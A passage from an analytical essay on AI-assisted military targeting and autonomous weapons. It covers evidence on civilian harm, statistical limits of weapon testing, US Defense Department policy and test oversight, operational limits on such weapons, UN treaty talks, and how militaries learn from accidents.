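Even with better records, an investigator could not compare strikes made with and without AI assistance in the American campaign against Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there. That leaves too few strikes without it for a comparison. An investigator could compare the campaign with an earlier war instead, but the pace was very different. Airwars found that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit more targets in the first 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months. The Pentagon had also cut most of its civilian-harm staff before the Iran war, so if the error rate were higher than in the earlier war, an investigator could not tell whether the software or the cuts were responsible.

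Dividing Iranian deaths by American strikes would not give an error rate. The Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted more than 1,200 civilian deaths by 10 March, but Israel was bombing Iran too, and the count of 13,500 American strikes covers a longer period. One strike can also kill many people, as at Minab, so the number of deaths does not show how many strikes went wrong.

In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) examine six conflicts, including those in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. They conclude that AI generates targets faster than people can validate them, and that drones have become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of the conflicts. Both findings concern the volume of attacks. Some of the drone deaths resulted from deliberate attacks on civilians, and many were caused by human-piloted drones, so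 they don't measure AI's accuracy.

According to the Arab Reporters investigation, American air operations in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president it covered. The journalists linked the civilian deaths to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. But Maven was also much more widely used by then than in 2017, so the effect of the rules cannot be separated from that of the software using this ratio. The Somali figures have the same limitation.

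For Gaza, an internal check reportedly found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, but the check did not compare this rate with the rate for suspects whom analysts had picked without Lavender. Analysts alone might have been right more or less often.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, reported in 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight had raised the share of drones hitting their target in Ukraine from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. If her figures are right, the improvement is very large, but they measure only whether a drone reaches the object its pilot chose. When the pilot has mistaken a civilian van for a military one, the software makes the drone more likely to hit it.

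## Testing, limits on use and learning from accidents

Wars have produced so few usable error rates that a force has to rely mostly on tests to estimate how often a new weapon will attack the wrong target. Even a long run of tests without a failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone examines 1,000 civilian vehicles in a test and attacks none of them. Its true failure rate may be zero, but a drone that attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000 would also have a 37% chance of passing. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time. It is roughly:

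*95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, because a weapon that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance (e^−3) of passing every trial. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the rate in Scharre's example of a weapon that fires on friendly aircraft, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

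Testers can run 30,000 trials without firing missiles by flying the camera and software over real traffic, with no warhead, and recording what the drone would have attacked. At 100 vehicles a day, that takes 300 days. Simulation is faster, but it tests the weapon only in the conditions that the programmers thought to include.

The trials also have to be independent. If 30,000 video frames come from 300 scenes, and the software classifies every frame of a scene the same way, the testers have run only 300 trials and can rule out only a failure rate above 1%. Likewise, a hundred drones that fly 300 missions together make 30,000 flights, but only 300 trials of a fault they all share.

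A new theatre weakens the result further, because the tests set no limit on failures in conditions they did not include. If *c* is the share of missions flown in such conditions, the most the tests can guarantee is:

*upper bound across all missions = (1 − c) × 3/n + c*

With 30,000 trials without a failure and only 1% of missions in untested conditions, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%. This worst case assumes that every mission in the new conditions fails. Engineers will usually have some reason to expect better, but Maven's poor results in the Philippines show that such expectations can be badly wrong.

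Software updates complicate testing because the earlier trials tested a different program. If developers release a new version every week and test it on 100 vehicles a day, each version gets 700 trials, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 230. A short retest is still worth doing because it can catch an update that has badly damaged the software, though not one that has introduced a rare error. A fault that occurs once in 100 trials, for example, will almost always show up within 300.

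An enemy that adapts is the hardest problem for testers, who can only try the tricks they have thought of. If the enemy finds a new trick, testers cannot use the 30,000 clean trials to estimate how often it will work.

### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, addresses several of these problems. It requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. Developers must test later changes to make sure critical safety features still work, and someone must monitor whether a change in the surroundings calls for more tests. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.

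The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But it sets no maximum failure rate. Officials must have "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and the directive lets them decide how many trials that takes.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A large change to the algorithms, targets or expected surroundings requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive review in an urgent case. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from review if an operator supervises them and their targets are objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit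 this exemption, even though Patriots caused some of the best-documented mistaken shootdowns. The battery would still have to undergo the ordinary tests.

Developers must show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, since a slow repair leaves the fault in service for longer, but it partly conflicts with the other requirements because every quick repair produces a version that has had few trials.

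The text dates from January 2023 and kept the central phrase of the earlier policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Scharre, 2023). It was still current in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). President Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered an update, due in early September. It also requires a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

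Because the directive covers only weapons, Maven and other decision-support software need not pass any of these tests. Weaker guidance does apply to such software. A 2021 Pentagon memo lists six tenets of responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of AI projects, called it "a memo" and "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon has not published it. NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

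### Who checks the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets test standards for autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates the results. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that the office did redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

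The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cuts did not directly reduce the number of trials. But the cuts left fewer people to notice flaws in the testing, such as 30,000 trials amounting to only 300, or every test taking place in the desert.

For a later audit, dated 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. The audit did not cover the test office, so it can't show the effect of the cuts. According to KJZZ, officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not match the responsible AI tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

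Ten projects are too few to represent the other 290, and some were at an early stage. Six officials also said their teams had identified risks of using the system in operations, which may be a sign of careful work. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a program that was safe when tested can become unsafe without anyone changing it if its data go out of date, for example when the enemy buys new trucks.

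Other recent policies favour speed. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, and to weigh the dangers of both delay and the weapon. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, so the details may have changed.

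Delaying a better defence leaves a base exposed for longer to attacks like the drone strike that killed three soldiers at Tower 22 in Jordan, and repeating an identical test wastes time. But whether a new test is needed depends largely on what officials count as a material change. A system moved from an empty American test range to a site next to a busy airport has the same software and purpose, but far more aircraft that it must not shoot will fly near it.

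The organisations that use autonomous weapons may also test them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's bill would also let a robotics command run its own operational tests. Users have good reason to want weapons that work, but a command that has promised to field drones quickly also has a reason to pass them. The smaller test office would then have more work to check.

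### Limits that keep a failure small

No test can rule out every fault, so commanders also need to limit what a faulty weapon can do. Each limit below reduces at least one of the factors that determine damage potential.

| Limit | What it reduces | Cost in combat | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Rate of wrong attacks, and harm per attack if few civilians live there | Targets escape by leaving | The weapon miscalculates its position |
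| Time | Minutes until the attacks stop | The weapon may expire before a target appears | The fault does its damage early |
| Target type | Rate of wrong attacks | The enemy can hide in types that are off limits | The software mislabels a forbidden object as a permitted one |
| Number of attacks | Attacks per unit | A massed assault can exceed the limit | One large bomb hits a full building |
| Staged release of updates | Units that share a new fault | Most units wait for improvements | The fault needs conditions that the first units don't meet |
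| Different software across the fleet | Units that share any one fault | The force must build and test two programs | Both programs use the same base model or target list |
| Human halt | Minutes until halted | Someone must watch, and radio signals can reveal positions | The enemy jams the link, or the attacks end too quickly |

Area and time limits work by reducing how many harmless objects the weapon examines. Suppose a drone searches 100 square kilometres an hour over land with two civilian trucks per square kilometre, and its software mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a target. In an hour it examines 200 trucks and has an 18% chance of mistaking at least one for a target. In ten minutes it examines 33, and the chance falls to 3%. The shorter search is also much less likely to find a real target, so the commander may have to send more drones.

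A limit on the number of attacks protects less if it applies to each drone separately, because 500 drones limited to one attack each could still make 500 wrong attacks. A limit for the whole fleet would require the drones to keep a shared count, which jamming could interrupt.

In a staged release, a force might install an update on 20 drones and have each fly ten missions before the rest receive it. If the update has a fault that occurs in one mission in 100, there is an 87% chance that it will appear in those 200 missions. A fault that occurs in one mission in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing. Staged release also delays fixes, and the delay can be deadly. In 1991, the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the attack there, and sending it to a few batteries first might have left others waiting even longer.

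Running different software on drones in the same fleet makes it rarer for all of them to fail together, but doesn't reduce the average number that fail. Suppose the whole fleet runs one program with a fault that makes every drone fail in 1% of missions. If half the fleet instead runs a second program with an independent fault that is equally common, all the drones fail together in only one mission in 10,000. But at least half of them fail in about 2% of missions, up from 1%. The change is worthwhile if losing or misdirecting the whole fleet would be much more than twice as bad as losing or misdirecting half of it. The second program also needs its own 30,000 trials.

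Whether a person can stop a weapon depends on what it does when it receives no signal. If it keeps attacking until ordered to stop, an enemy can prolong a failure by jamming the order. If it attacks only while it receives a regular signal to continue, jamming stops it, which makes it safe for bystanders but also useless. The second design is better where civilians are nearby, but a force defending itself against a massed missile attack might choose the first, because silence from headquarters could mean that the enemy's attack is succeeding.

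Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must write contracts that prevent any company from disabling or degrading an AI system they rely on, according to Mondaq. This protects the military from a contractor who objects to a war. It also means a manufacturer who discovers a dangerous fault cannot switch the fleet off remotely, so the armed forces need their own way to do so.

### What the UN talks agreed in 2026

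Governments have discussed several of the same limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, proposed restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also proposed that a weapon should not significantly change its mission settings without a person's involvement, even by learning during the mission.

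The draft also required that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. Under that wording, a state could rely on a self-destruct timer and give people no way to stop the weapon.

The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, their chair said when presenting the report that it included ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The limits in the December draft may therefore not be in the final report.

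Countries also disagree about what the text means. In a second United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Russia saw no convincing case for more restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

In November the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before. The talks have produced no binding limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search or how often it may fire.

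The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed stricter rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, while a farm truck or an office becomes a target only because of how someone uses it. Under this limit, autonomous weapons would not make the judgments that are hardest for software. A weapon could still mistake the truck for a tank, and the rules would not cover Maven, because the talks concern weapons rather than software that recommends targets.

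### How industry and armed forces learn from accidents

An American employer must report a worker's death to the federal safety regulator within eight hours, and an amputation or hospitalization within 24. Inspectors can enter the workplace and impose fines. The independent Chemical Safety Board investigates the causes of serious chemical accidents and publishes its findings. Injured workers usually have to accept compensation from a set scheme instead of suing their employer, but they can sue the maker of the machine. A jury awarded $10 million to the family of the worker killed by a robot arm in 1979.

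Layne could count robot deaths because employers have to report them, although employers still leave some injuries out of their reports and inspectors visit only a small share of workplaces each year. Nobody outside government could make a similar count of mistaken strikes planned with AI. Central Command could not establish whether it had used AI in the strike that killed a student at al-Qaim.

When a strike kills the wrong people, the armed force that carried it out usually investigates and decides how much to publish. The Pentagon has yet to release its findings on Minab. Lawsuits rarely force disclosure. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that built the Aegis system, but in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because the shootdown was a combat activity. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million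 without admitting liability. That settlement gave the companies no financial reason to redesign the Aegis displays.

Outside investigators have been valuable when they have had access. The GAO's report on Dhahran explained the clock error precisely enough for engineers to avoid it. But the GAO works for Congress and chooses its subjects one at a time, so it does not examine every mistaken strike.

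Armed forces can learn very well from accidents in peacetime. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and uses their statements only to prevent another crash. A separate board collects evidence that the Air Force can release and courts can use. A mechanic who skipped a check can therefore admit it to the safety board without giving evidence to a prosecutor. The Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1947 and fewer than two in most recent years, though better aircraft account for part of that improvement.

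Secrecy evidently does not stop an organisation from correcting its own mistakes if its leaders want to. The Navy acted on the lessons from the loss of the USS Thresher within months by starting the successful SUBSAFE programme, although it kept most records of its inquiry secret until 2020, when a lawsuit by a retired submarine captain led it to begin releasing them.

Submarine accidents gave the Navy an unusually strong reason to learn because they killed its own crews and destroyed expensive ships. A mistaken strike on foreign civilians harms the attacking force much less, and its commanders may never find out that the strike hit the wrong house. Outside pressure therefore matters more for learning from such strikes than it did for SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program.

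Military officials give several reasons for keeping accident reports secret. An enemy might learn from a report which markings confuse the software or how low a drone must fly to escape a radar. A report could also expose an informant or an ally's intelligence. Witnesses may speak more freely in private, and publishing too early could prejudice a trial.

These are good reasons to withhold technical details and names, but much weaker reasons to withhold how many strikes hit the wrong target, whether AI helped select those targets, and when anyone had last checked the data. An enemy could gain little from learning that a record was seven years old. The Pentagon released most of the Vincennes investigation within two months of the 1988 shootdown. It removed classified passages, but the public could still learn that the crew had misread the airliner's altitude.
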